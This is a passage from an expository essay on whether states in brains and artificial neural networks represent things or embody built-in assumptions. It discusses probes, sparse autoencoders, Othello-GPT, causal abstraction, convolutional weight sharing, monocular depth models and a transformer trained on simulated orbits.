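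This result comes closest of those here to showing a state that holds a prior and affects behaviour. It is evidence for a represented assumption if the state is about where the patch will be, but for something closer to a built-in habit if the state is only a trace of recent choices. The assumption is also temporary and specific to an experiment, whereas vision scientists attribute to people a lasting belief that light comes from above.

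Recording alone will probably not decide between these descriptions. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, a 2026 study, used light to suppress activity in the secondary motor cortex on a random fifth of trials while mice were choosing. The mice then repeated their past choices less often and responded more slowly. Findling and colleagues had decoded the odds from the same region, so some of what they found may be a tendency to repeat. But the two studies used different tasks, and nobody has shown that the signals are the same. A better test would change the signal in the wheel-turning task and measure behaviour other than turning, such as how long a mouse waits for its water after choosing. A mouse that represents the odds should wait longer when it has chosen the likelier side, even if it hasn't been turning that way.

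## What supports a claim that a state inside a neural network represents something?

A neuroscientist has to record from a sample of cells and disturb a few of them to find out what a signal in a mouse's brain does. Artificial neural networks are much easier to examine, because a researcher can read every number inside one, change any of them, and run the network again on the same input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what work would remain if we had this kind of access to brains. Much would remain, because someone would still have to work out which numbers belong together and what, if anything, they represent.

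### From numbers to labels

Each layer of a neural network receives a list of numbers, called activations, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The simplest way to look for a representation is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input from these lists. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and researchers suspect that they distinguish questions from statements. They collect sentences, label each one as a question or a statement, and look for probe weights that make the weighted sum of the activations positive for questions and negative for statements. If the weights are 1 and −2, activations of 5 and 1 give a sum of 3, so the probe classifies the sentence as a question.

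A probe like this is linear, so its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The candidate vehicle is the position of the activations along that direction. A non-linear probe is itself a small network and can combine activations in more complicated ways. In both cases the researchers choose the property, the categories, the example sentences and the type of probe, but the network being probed determines how accurate the probe can be on new examples. High accuracy shows that an experimenter can decode the property from the activations, but not that the rest of the network does.

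Single units are hard to label because one unit often responds to several unrelated things, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) explain in *Unboxing the Black Box*. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations by adding up a few directions from a large set. Researchers call these directions features, and can find them without specifying in advance which properties to look for. The goal, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), is a one-to-one match between features and concepts that people can interpret.

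In the version that *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes, the researcher still chooses the size of the stock and the number of features, k, that the autoencoder may use at a time. Training then reduces the squared difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. Suppose the activations are (3, 4). If the stock contains only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder needs both, at strengths 3 and 4. If the stock also contains (0.6, 0.8), that one feature at strength 5 rebuilds the activations exactly. We would therefore report two features with the first stock and one with the second, although the activations are the same.

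Something similar happens in real networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) discuss "feature splitting", in which how many features researchers find, and how fine-grained they are, depends on the researchers' settings, and there is no principled basis for preferring one result. They also note that people use "feature" both for a direction inside a network and for what the direction stands for, which confuses a vehicle with its content.

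An autoencoder's features have no names, so a person or another language model labels each one by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known example, a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for text that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and for pictures of the bridge. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also have been active for these inputs, so Templeton and colleagues checked what else activated this one and found that it reached its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

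The network determines which inputs activate a feature and how strongly, but the researcher chooses which inputs to test and whether the feature's label should cover weak responses as well as strong ones. A label covering every input that activates the feature, however weakly, might have to be much vaguer.

The last method is to intervene. Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model normally said it had none, but now it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature can affect what the model writes. Activations that high never occur in ordinary use, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what the feature does at its usual strength. In an intervention, the researcher chooses what to change, by how much, and which effects to look for, but the network determines what the effects are.

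### A network trained on lists of moves

The most thoroughly studied case is a network that learned to predict moves in the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Since a disc can change colour many times, a list of the moves so far does not directly show which colour each disc is now.

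In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as D3, which the network received as arbitrary symbols. Nothing in its input indicated that there was a board, that D3 was next to E3, or that discs had colours. After training, the move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. The researchers also trained a version on data that excluded all games beginning with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

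Li and colleagues then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer, not much better than their error rate of about 27 per cent on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer, but more than 25 per cent of the time on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board, but not in a linear form.

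However, a non-linear probe might do some of the computation itself. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that, in an extreme case, the probe could be a powerful model that extracts the list of moves from the activations and works out the board from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same worry about the original study. The comparison with the random network helps, because that network's activations also preserve information about the moves, and the same kind of probe couldn't work out the board from them. But the trained network might have computed something simpler than the colours of the discs, and the probe might then have worked out the colours from that.

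Li and colleagues also adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and then let the network finish its calculation. If the network used this information, its predictions should now fit the altered board. In 1,000 test cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Without the intervention, they contained 2.68 errors when compared with the same altered boards. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

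The follow-up work began when Nanda noticed a unit in the network that seemed to respond when D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and when D1 was black and E2 was white on even-numbered moves. Because the players alternate, the same one of these two discs belonged to the player about to move in both cases. Nanda therefore tried labelling the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and a linear probe then worked.

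Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested this systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes reached at most 75 per cent accuracy with the old labels and 99.6 per cent with the new ones, slightly more than the non-linear probes had achieved. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same result from a separate study, with accuracy rising from 90.8 per cent at the first layer to 99.5 per cent at the last.

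A little algebra shows why the old labels failed. For a given square, let *s* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Suppose the network's activations carry *s* and *t*. A linear probe for colour computes *as* + *bt* + *c*, and we want the result to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

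| About to move | Disc belongs to | Colour of disc | What the probe needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | player | black | *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 |
| Black | opponent | white | −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0 |
| White | player | white | *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 |
| White | opponent | black | −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0 |

Adding the first and last conditions gives 2*c* > 0, and adding the middle two gives 2*c* < 0, so no choice of weights can satisfy both. A non-linear probe can in effect multiply *s* by *t*, and the product is positive exactly when the disc is black. Nanda suspects that the original probes learned to do this. If so, the final step in classifying discs as black or white happened in the probes, not in the network. The linear probes could still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones, so they did better than chance.

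The new labels also made it easier to intervene. To turn one of "your" discs into one of "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc, and the network's predictions then fit the changed board with an average of 0.02 errors.

### What did the new labels reveal?

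Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" into "black" or "white", so both sets of labels describe the same boards. One could therefore see the change of labels as a better description of the network rather than a discovery about it. Nanda and colleagues partly support this view. They say that the original labels illustrate the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", and that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. They imagine a unit whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The unit represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

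Yet the new labels did reveal a fact about the network that could have been otherwise. Moving the activations in the "mine" direction affects the predicted moves in the same way whoever is about to play. If we describe that direction in terms of black and white, its effect reverses with every move. Nanda and colleagues also found components that take information only from every second move, and so from only one player's moves. A different network could have tracked black and white discs directly, and then the original linear probes would have worked. So the researchers discovered a vehicle, in that they found which activations the network treats alike from one move to the next.

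The network predicts both players' moves, so "mine" can only mean "belonging to the player about to move", not that the network regards some discs as its own. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) calls the same two categories "current" and "opponent". No experiment on the network could give a reason to prefer one pair of words over the other, so this choice seems to be part of what Egan calls the gloss.

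The network only ever received lists of moves, so its states might represent facts about those lists rather than about a board. The impossible boards are some evidence against this, because no legal list of moves leads to them, yet the network's predictions after the intervention were nearly all correct for them. We can therefore predict more by describing the states square by square than by describing them as summaries of possible games. These predictions are the same whether we think of the squares as parts of a physical board or of an abstract pattern with the same structure.

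The encoded board also explains the network's moves only in part. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one at which the probes could recover the whole board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few empty squares remain. But interventions on the encoded board still worked late in the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network probably has more than one way to find legal moves, and it uses the encoded board in at least one of them.

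*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network holds a second copy of the board. The researchers removed the part of the activations that lay along the probe's directions, then trained a new probe on the rest. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, which they count as chance, and they conclude that the representation is unique. Strictly, the result rules out only a second copy that a linear probe can read, and this network's history is a reason to take that restriction seriously.

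Even a single set of directions can be described in more than one way. The linear probes use 192 directions, one for each of the three states ("mine", "yours" and "empty") of each of the 64 squares. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that has one list of numbers for each square, one for each state, and a rule for combining them. It was 99 per cent accurate with about 57,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,000 for the linear probes, and they could almost recover the 192 directions from it. About 60 per cent of the squares with the most similar lists were neighbours on the board, far more than in two control probes.

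Interventions based on this probe left almost no errors, though the researchers tried ten strengths for each change, so each change had several chances to succeed. They do not claim that the network uses separate representations of squares and colours. This caution seems right, because the two kinds of probe pick out nearly the same directions, so a successful intervention with one gives little reason to prefer its description to the other's.

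### When a good fit is too easy to find

The Othello study used a random network as an important control, but researchers who label features do not always use one. Autoencoders were appealing partly because people could make sense of the features they found, a claim made in the title of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, report that automatic interpretability scores for features do not distinguish a trained transformer from one with random weights. The paper was earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title attributes the problem more to the scores than to the autoencoders.

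A network with random weights still responds differently to different words, just as the random Othello network's activations kept some information about the moves. If some direction is active whenever the word "bridge" appears, "bridge" is an accurate label for the inputs that activate it, but no training has shaped the network to use that direction for anything. A trained network may use the features that an autoencoder finds in it, but interventions are needed to show this, because an accurate label isn't enough.

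In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual standards lead to a single explanation even when researchers can check every candidate. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn combinations of "on" and "off" into "on" or "off", and used networks small enough to list all the possible explanations. Several *circuits*, or parts of a network that can do the task alone, could reproduce the behaviour of the same network, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the network's causal structure, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

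A network with two inputs, A and B, shows how there can be more than one circuit. Its output should be on when exactly one input is on. Four units come on in these cases:

- Unit 1: A is on and B is off.
- Unit 2: B is on and A is off.
- Unit 3: at least one input is on.
- Unit 4: both inputs are on.

The network adds up units 1, 2 and 3, subtracts unit 4, and turns its output on if the total is at least 1. If only A is on, the total is 1 + 0 + 1 − 0 = 2. If both inputs are on, it is 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. If we remove units 3 and 4, the total is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so the output is still right. The same is true if we remove units 1 and 2 instead. A researcher who found only units 1 and 2 would say that the network tests for either of two cases, while one who found only units 3 and 4 would say that it tests for "at least one, but not both".

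Each is right about the units they studied but wrong that the rest do nothing. A full description would mention both circuits, so this kind of disagreement is not very deep. How to interpret a single circuit is harder to settle, because two interpretations can agree about every physical event in it, as they do for the electronic gate that computes AND or OR depending on which voltage counts as "true".

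Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network contains its own explanation, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the activations at each layer. By this standard, each half of the four-unit network is an incomplete explanation, even though it gives the right outputs. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is always one correct way to divide a network up. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real mechanism, and Williams and colleagues think that which level matters most depends largely on what researchers want to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test is a good way to catch an explanation that leaves out half the mechanism. But it only compares predicted activations with actual ones, so it can't distinguish between two interpretations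 that predict the same activations.

### When does a network carry out an algorithm?

Geiger and colleagues use *causal abstraction* to say what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. Interventions on the algorithm and corresponding interventions on the network should have the same results. Their main example is a task in which someone sees two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm checks whether the shapes are the same, whether the faces have the same expression, and whether those two results agree.

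Here is a simple network for the task. The inputs x₁ and x₂ stand for the shapes, x₃ and x₄ for the faces, and each is 0 or 1. There are four units in the middle:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The output is "yes" if h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄. We propose that h₁ and h₂ together encode whether the shapes are the same (both are 0) or different (one of them is 1). Likewise, h₃ and h₄ encode whether the faces are the same or different.

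We can test this by running the network on two identical shapes (1, 1) and two different faces (1, 0). The middle units are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the network correctly outputs "no". We then run it on a case with different shapes (1, 0), where h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, and copy those two values into the first run. This corresponds to changing the algorithm's result for the shapes from "same" to "different". Neither pair then matches, so the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". The network's output also changes to "yes", because both pairs of middle units now sum to 1.

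If this works for all such changes, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues express the condition as

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

The function ω maps an intervention *i* on the network *L* to the corresponding intervention on the algorithm *H*, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

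Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. If one unit holds *p* + *q* and another holds *p* − *q*, neither holds *p*, but half their sum does. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on a task like the shapes-and-faces one, they couldn't match the algorithm to any groups of units. They did find it after rotating the space of activations, which means reading weighted sums of units instead of individual units. The method therefore has to allow some translation from units to variables, which raises the question of how much to allow.

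Their own example of what can go wrong is a system with two internal variables. One records whether the shapes are the same, and the other records the final answer, which the system computes directly from all four inputs. No part of the system records whether the faces are the same, but we can work that out from the two variables. For example, if the shapes are the same and the answer is "yes", the faces must be the same. If a translation does this, the system counts as implementing the three-step algorithm. But to change only the result for the shapes, we have to fix one variable and also rewrite the rule that produces the other.

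Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, if we allow any translation between a network's states and an algorithm's steps, the network implements every algorithm for a task it performs correctly. The proof assumes that the network is large enough and that its layers roughly preserve all the information they receive. The problem is similar to that of a probe that is too powerful, because when the layers lose no information, a complicated enough translation can itself compute whatever steps an algorithm requires.

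Geiger and colleagues reply that such translations are hard to find in practice. They say Sutter's team had great difficulty finding them even though the theorem guaranteed that they existed, and in some cases couldn't learn them with multi-layered networks. They also accept the theorem's conclusion. A researcher can use even a strange translation to work out exactly how to change the network so that it behaves as if one step of the algorithm had come out differently. Geiger and colleagues are willing to call this implementation, but they deny that every implemented algorithm explains much.

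In their view, an algorithm is explanatory mainly because it helps us predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child compares shapes and faces by the three-step algorithm, the child should also be able to compare shapes and arrows. We can test the simple network above in the same way by coding an upward arrow as 2 and a downward arrow as 0, then showing the network two different shapes (1, 0) and two different arrows (2, 0). Neither pair matches, so the answer should be "yes". But h₁ + h₂ is 1 and h₃ + h₄ is 2, so the network outputs "no". It was comparing the sizes of the two differences. That method gives the right answers as long as every input is 0 or 1, so the middle units represent sameness at most within that range.

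This also gives some support to the preference for linear translations. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others (2025), who used only linear translations to locate steps of algorithms in language models. The results helped predict how the models would do on altered tasks, such as checking whether a price lies within a range when the price is in Turkish lira. We decide which new cases matter, but whether a translation predicts them correctly depends on the network.

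### From causal role to content

A network state that corresponds to a step in an algorithm has a causal role, but it may not represent anything. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for representation that Harding (2023) drew from philosophical theories. The state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The features of a random network can meet the first condition but not the second. The Othello network's "mine" and "yours" directions meet both, since probes can read the board from them and interventions on them change the network's moves. They also seem to meet the third, because after an intervention the activations fit a board that differs from the real one.

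Testing whether a network uses the information in a state is difficult. Researchers sometimes remove every direction from which a linear probe can read a property, then see whether performance suffers. Williams and colleagues report Harding's objection that this method can't distinguish the proposed content from other contents that correlate with it. For example, if texts about bridges are usually also about San Francisco, removing the directions for one may also remove information about the other.

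Whether a network misrepresents something can depend on which algorithm we use to describe it. Suppose a trained network follows the three-step algorithm except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same and then gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents those faces. But a more complicated algorithm with the exception built in would fit the network perfectly, and on that description no step would go wrong. Geiger and colleagues suggest preferring the simple algorithm because simple ones are likely to predict more, or because a larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it. If only the first reason applies, whether the network has made an error depends partly on which description we find more useful, as Egan would expect.

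Beckmann and Queloz describe a way to avoid this. Mollo and Millière (2025) argue that training selects internal states for their effects, which can give a state the function of representing something, much as in Shea's account of the rat in the maze. In the Othello network, training presumably preserved activations that matched the board because they improved predictions, so a state that doesn't match the board is a failure whichever algorithm we prefer. This account also explains why a feature in a random network represents nothing, however well we can label it. But it doesn't settle how to describe the content, since training would have rewarded the same states whether we say they represent discs or places in an abstract pattern.

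The wording matters more if networks represent whole facts. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes *propositional interpretability*, which aims to explain AI systems in terms of propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and attitudes towards them, such as believing them or wanting them to be true. Williams and colleagues credit Chalmers with pointing out that talk of "features" hides the difference between representing Paris and representing that Paris is the capital of France. The Othello network is a simple case for studying this difference. Each of the 192 directions corresponds to a proposition such as "D3 holds a disc belonging to the player about to move". The probe designed by Lee and colleagues splits such propositions into a square and its state, but nobody has shown that the network does the same.

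Attitudes such as belief are harder to establish. Williams and colleagues describe several attempts to find a language model's "beliefs" by training probes to tell true sentences from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes did not generalise well to new kinds of sentence, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if it also causes behaviour that fits its content. Marks and Tegmark (2024) responded with better test sentences and interventions on the states they found. Even so, a state that affects what a model writes may track what is true, what the surrounding text presents as true, or what the model is about to write.

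A language model can describe another model's activations in sentences, which can express propositions where one-word labels can't. But the describing model then acts as a very powerful non-linear probe, and it can draw on a great deal of information learned in its own training. Suppose the activations carry only the words "the orange bridge in San Francisco". The describing model could easily write "the Golden Gate Bridge", even though the other model had not yet identified the bridge.

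A related problem arises when researchers ask models to describe their own activations. Williams and colleagues discuss experiments by Lindsey (2025) at Anthropic that placed a state in a model's activations to see whether the model could report it. In 2026, Lederman and Mahowald argued that the results show models can detect a change in their activations, but do not show that models have direct access to what the new state is about. A correct description could therefore be partly a guess, and its wording alone would not reveal this.

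## Does a trained network make assumptions about its environment?

The directions that researchers found in the Othello network concern particular squares in a particular game. An environmental assumption is a more general claim, for example about all images or all orbits. A network can get such an assumption from its designer or its training data, and researchers often have a record of both the design and the data.

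### A pattern that means the same everywhere

A convolutional network, commonly used for images, applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes this as a constraint that some weights must be zero and others must be equal. The zeros limit each unit to a small patch of the image. The equalities, known as weight sharing, make every unit in a layer respond to the same pattern. *Deep Learning Estimation of Absorbed Dose for Nuclear Medicine Diagnostics* (2018) says, as is common, that weight sharing "encodes the assumption" that local patterns matter in a similar way wherever they appear.

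Take a row of six pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is light. Five units each receive two neighbouring pixels, multiply the left one by *a* and the right one by *b*, and add the results. We want a unit to output 1 where dark changes to light and 0 everywhere else. In every training picture, the change comes between the second and third pixels:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1

If the five units share their weights, training has to find one pair, *a* and *b*, that works for all of them. The second unit receives 0 and 1 and should output 1, so *b* must be 1. The third receives 1 and 1 and should output 0, so *a* must be −1. Given a new picture, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, the network outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, which is correct even though no training picture had an edge in that position.

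If each unit has its own weights, the fourth unit learns only from the pair 1 and 1, for which it should output 0. Any two weights that add up to zero produce that output. Suppose they start at 0.3 and 0.1. Because both inputs are the same, standard training lowers both weights by the same amount and stops at 0.1 and −0.1. On the new picture, this unit outputs −0.1 instead of 1.

Weight sharing is therefore a clear case of a built-in assumption, although no state of the network represents the claim that patterns mean the same everywhere. We can point to the feature, the equality of the weights, and predict how removing it harms learning. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) calculates the benefit for a simplified case in which different positions in the image are statistically unrelated. Sharing then speeds up learning by a factor of exactly the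 number of positions, because the filter learns from all of them at once.

The assumption affects how the network learns during training. If we gave each of the five units its own copy of the weights −1 and 1 after training, the network would still give the same outputs for every picture. Someone who studied only the finished network's behaviour could not tell whether its designer had required the weights to be equal.

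The constraint also does not guarantee that the whole network will treat a pattern the same way everywhere. Designers often add a border of zeros around an image. If we put a 0 to the left of a uniformly bright row, our filter outputs 1 at the left border and 0 elsewhere, so later layers receive a signal that marks the border. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) shows that convolutional networks can use such effects to encode absolute position, even far from the edge of the image. Training can thus partly undo what the designer built in, which can improve performance when position is informative.

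### Judging distance from one picture

Position is very informative about distance. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, describe two ways to calculate the distance Z of a car from a single picture:

Z = fH/h  or  Z = fY/y

In both formulas, f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The first uses the car's real height, H, and its height in the image, h. The second uses the camera's height above the road, Y, and how far below the horizon the car touches the road in the image, y. If f is 700, the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the wheels meet the road 70 pixels below the horizon, the second formula gives a distance of 700 × 1.5/70 = 15 metres. The first method requires an assumption about the size of cars, while the second requires flat ground and a camera whose height and tilt are known.

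Van Dijk and de Croon tested which method a network called MonoDepth used to estimate distance. They cut cars out of photographs and pasted them into others, as if the cars were up to three times as far away. The photographs came from KITTI, a collection taken from a moving car and used to train MonoDepth. When they changed both the size and the position of a car correctly, the network's estimates stayed close to the right distance. When they changed only the position, the estimates were slightly too large and more variable. When they changed only the size, the estimated distance did not change.

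The network might still estimate the camera's tilt from each picture. The horizon implied by its depth estimates would move exactly as far as the horizon in the image if it did so perfectly, and not at all if it treated the tilt as fixed. Van Dijk and de Croon found that the implied horizon moved 60 per cent as far in ordinary KITTI pictures, and 71 per cent as far when they cropped pictures higher or lower to imitate tilts of two or three degrees. If a tilt moved everything in our example down by 20 pixels, a network that ignored the tilt would estimate the car's distance as 700 × 1.5/90 = 11.7 metres, while one that corrected for 71 per cent of it would estimate 13.9 metres.

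So MonoDepth's success depends on a roughly constant tilt, but less strictly than if it ignored tilt. Part of its processing evidently responds to the camera's tilt in the current picture. It doesn't fully correct for changes in tilt, and to that extent it seems to have a built-in assumption from training, since KITTI's camera was fixed rigidly to one car. But van Dijk and de Croon measured only inputs and outputs, so they did not find which feature of the network is responsible. They also tested only this network and never varied the camera's height.

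*CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did vary the camera height, in a driving simulator. It tested a network that locates other vehicles from a single image and was trained on pictures taken from car height. Raising the camera by 0.76 metres lowered the network's score from 76.5 to 41.0 per cent on a loose standard for locating vehicles, and from 53.8 to 7.2 per cent on a strict one. Distance was the main problem, since supplying the true distances brought the loose score back to 76.2. On average, the network put vehicles 0.63 metres too close. If it had used only the second formula with the old camera height, it would have put a car 15 metres away at about 10 metres, so it presumably relies on other evidence too.

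Kumar and colleagues' remedy turns the camera's height into a represented assumption. Their system also estimates distance with the second formula, using the camera's actual height, and averages the result with the network's estimate. Anyone who moves the system from a car to a truck can change the stored height, much as an installer can correct the entry in the digital thermostat. The assumption that the road is flat, however, remains built into the formula.

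### What current depth models take for granted

Current models train on pictures from many cameras, which ought to make them less dependent on any one camera. Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, tested this by cropping the middle of a photograph and enlarging it to the original size. This produces the picture a longer lens would have taken from the same spot. Nothing in the scene has moved, so the estimated distances should stay the same. Noor and Arifin use an exponent, α, to summarise how the estimates change instead. A zoom of s multiplies the estimated distance by s^−α, so α is 0 for a correct model and 1 for a model that treats zooming as moving closer.

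For Depth Anything V2, a widely used model, α was 0.95. In one street scene, a threefold zoom reduced its distance estimate for the same points from 28.5 to 7.8 metres. The test shows that the model fails to allow for a change of lens, but not whether the error comes from how large things look or from how far below the horizon they appear. Noor and Arifin conclude that the model estimates distance mainly from how large things look. But a twofold zoom also doubles how far below the horizon a car's wheels appear, so both of van Dijk and de Croon's formulas would halve the distance if f stayed fixed.

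Models that estimate the camera's focal length as well as the distances did better, with α between 0.31 and 0.36, but at a threefold zoom their estimates of focal length grew only 1.6 to 2.1 times. When Noor and Arifin gave one of these models, Depth Pro, the true focal length, its α dropped to about zero. So the error came from a single internal estimate, which the rest of the calculation used correctly.

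Their explanation of that error has the same form as the Bayesian estimate of speed. Suppose the logarithms of the training cameras' focal lengths have a spread of τ, and the evidence in a picture has noise with a spread of σ. The best guess then moves only a fraction of the way from the average training camera to what the picture suggests:

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If this fraction is 0.6, a threefold zoom raises the estimate by a factor of 3^0.6, or about 1.9. Noor and Arifin undid the effect by dividing by the fraction, which reduced Depth Pro's α to 0.04 and barely worsened its results on ordinary photographs. Depth Pro seems to represent the focal length of the camera that took a particular picture, because later steps use the estimate and the estimate can be wrong. It need not represent the claim that most cameras resemble those in its training set. A fixed fraction would be enough, like the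 gains in the speed example, and would be a built-in assumption.

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, separate the two kinds of content more directly. They asked eleven vision-language models which of two objects in a picture was closer. In ordinary photographs, when one object is clearly lower in the picture, it is closer 76.3 per cent of the time. The models did much worse when the lower object was farther away. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered correctly for 94.4 per cent of computer-generated scenes in which position and size agreed with depth, but for only 42.8 per cent of those in which position was misleading. Yet a linear probe could read the correct order from its activations in 99.0 per cent of the misleading scenes. When Zou and Marttinen strengthened this signal, the model's accuracy rose to 71.4 per cent.

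In this model, then, some state carries the true order of the objects, and the preference for the lower object must enter later, when the model turns its states into an answer. That preference is a built-in assumption that conflicts with something the model represents. The intervention helped some of the other models even more, but it did little for InternVL3-38B and made two Gemma-4 models less accurate on real photographs, so the same account may not apply to all of them.

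Inferring a model's assumptions from its mistakes is easy but often wrong. Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Proven*, built a program that assigns a likely cause, such as a reflective surface, to each place where a depth model fails. The "reflection" label agreed well with independent annotations on two collections of real photographs but not on computer-generated images, because it had mostly been tracking gaps in the depth sensor's readings, which computer-generated images don't have. Across all its labels, the program agreed with five human raters no more than chance would predict. Someone who concluded from such labels that a model "assumes surfaces are matt" would only be ascribing that assumption to it.

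### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could acquire Newton's law of gravitation, a much broader assumption than a typical camera height, by predicting the paths of planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions at regular intervals. Its predictions became very accurate, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

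Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had also adopted Newtonian mechanics by fine-tuning it, that is, training it a little further on new tasks. A few examples are compatible with many rules, so the rule that a network learns from them shows which kinds of rule it tends to learn. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything that happens next. The researchers made 100 small sets of examples, each with a different quantity calculated from these properties, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each set. If the copies extrapolated from the Newtonian properties, they should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. But they often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar ones.

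In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun. They then used a program that searches for a short formula to fit the predictions, and repeated the search on five samples. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
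| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't include distance. For comparison, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and it predicted the force in each new case from the two most similar known cases. The search then recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But one fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and each sample was a different random selection of them. A search for formulas always returns something, and if the predictions are poor, it can easily return a different formula each time. The table is good evidence that the network's predictions of force don't follow Newton's law, but the five strange laws are only ascribed to the network.

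The network may also not have needed forces to predict its training data. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so each followed a fixed ellipse that Kepler's geometrical laws were enough to predict. A planet's mass also hardly affects its path. Making a planet a thousand times heavier, from a millionth to a thousandth of the sun's mass, multiplies the force by a thousand but shortens its year by only about 0.05 per cent. A network could therefore predict orbits almost perfectly without any information about the planet's mass, which the force test required. Vafa and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which did no better. Their first force test also rescaled the forces so that mass dropped out, and the predictions were still poor.

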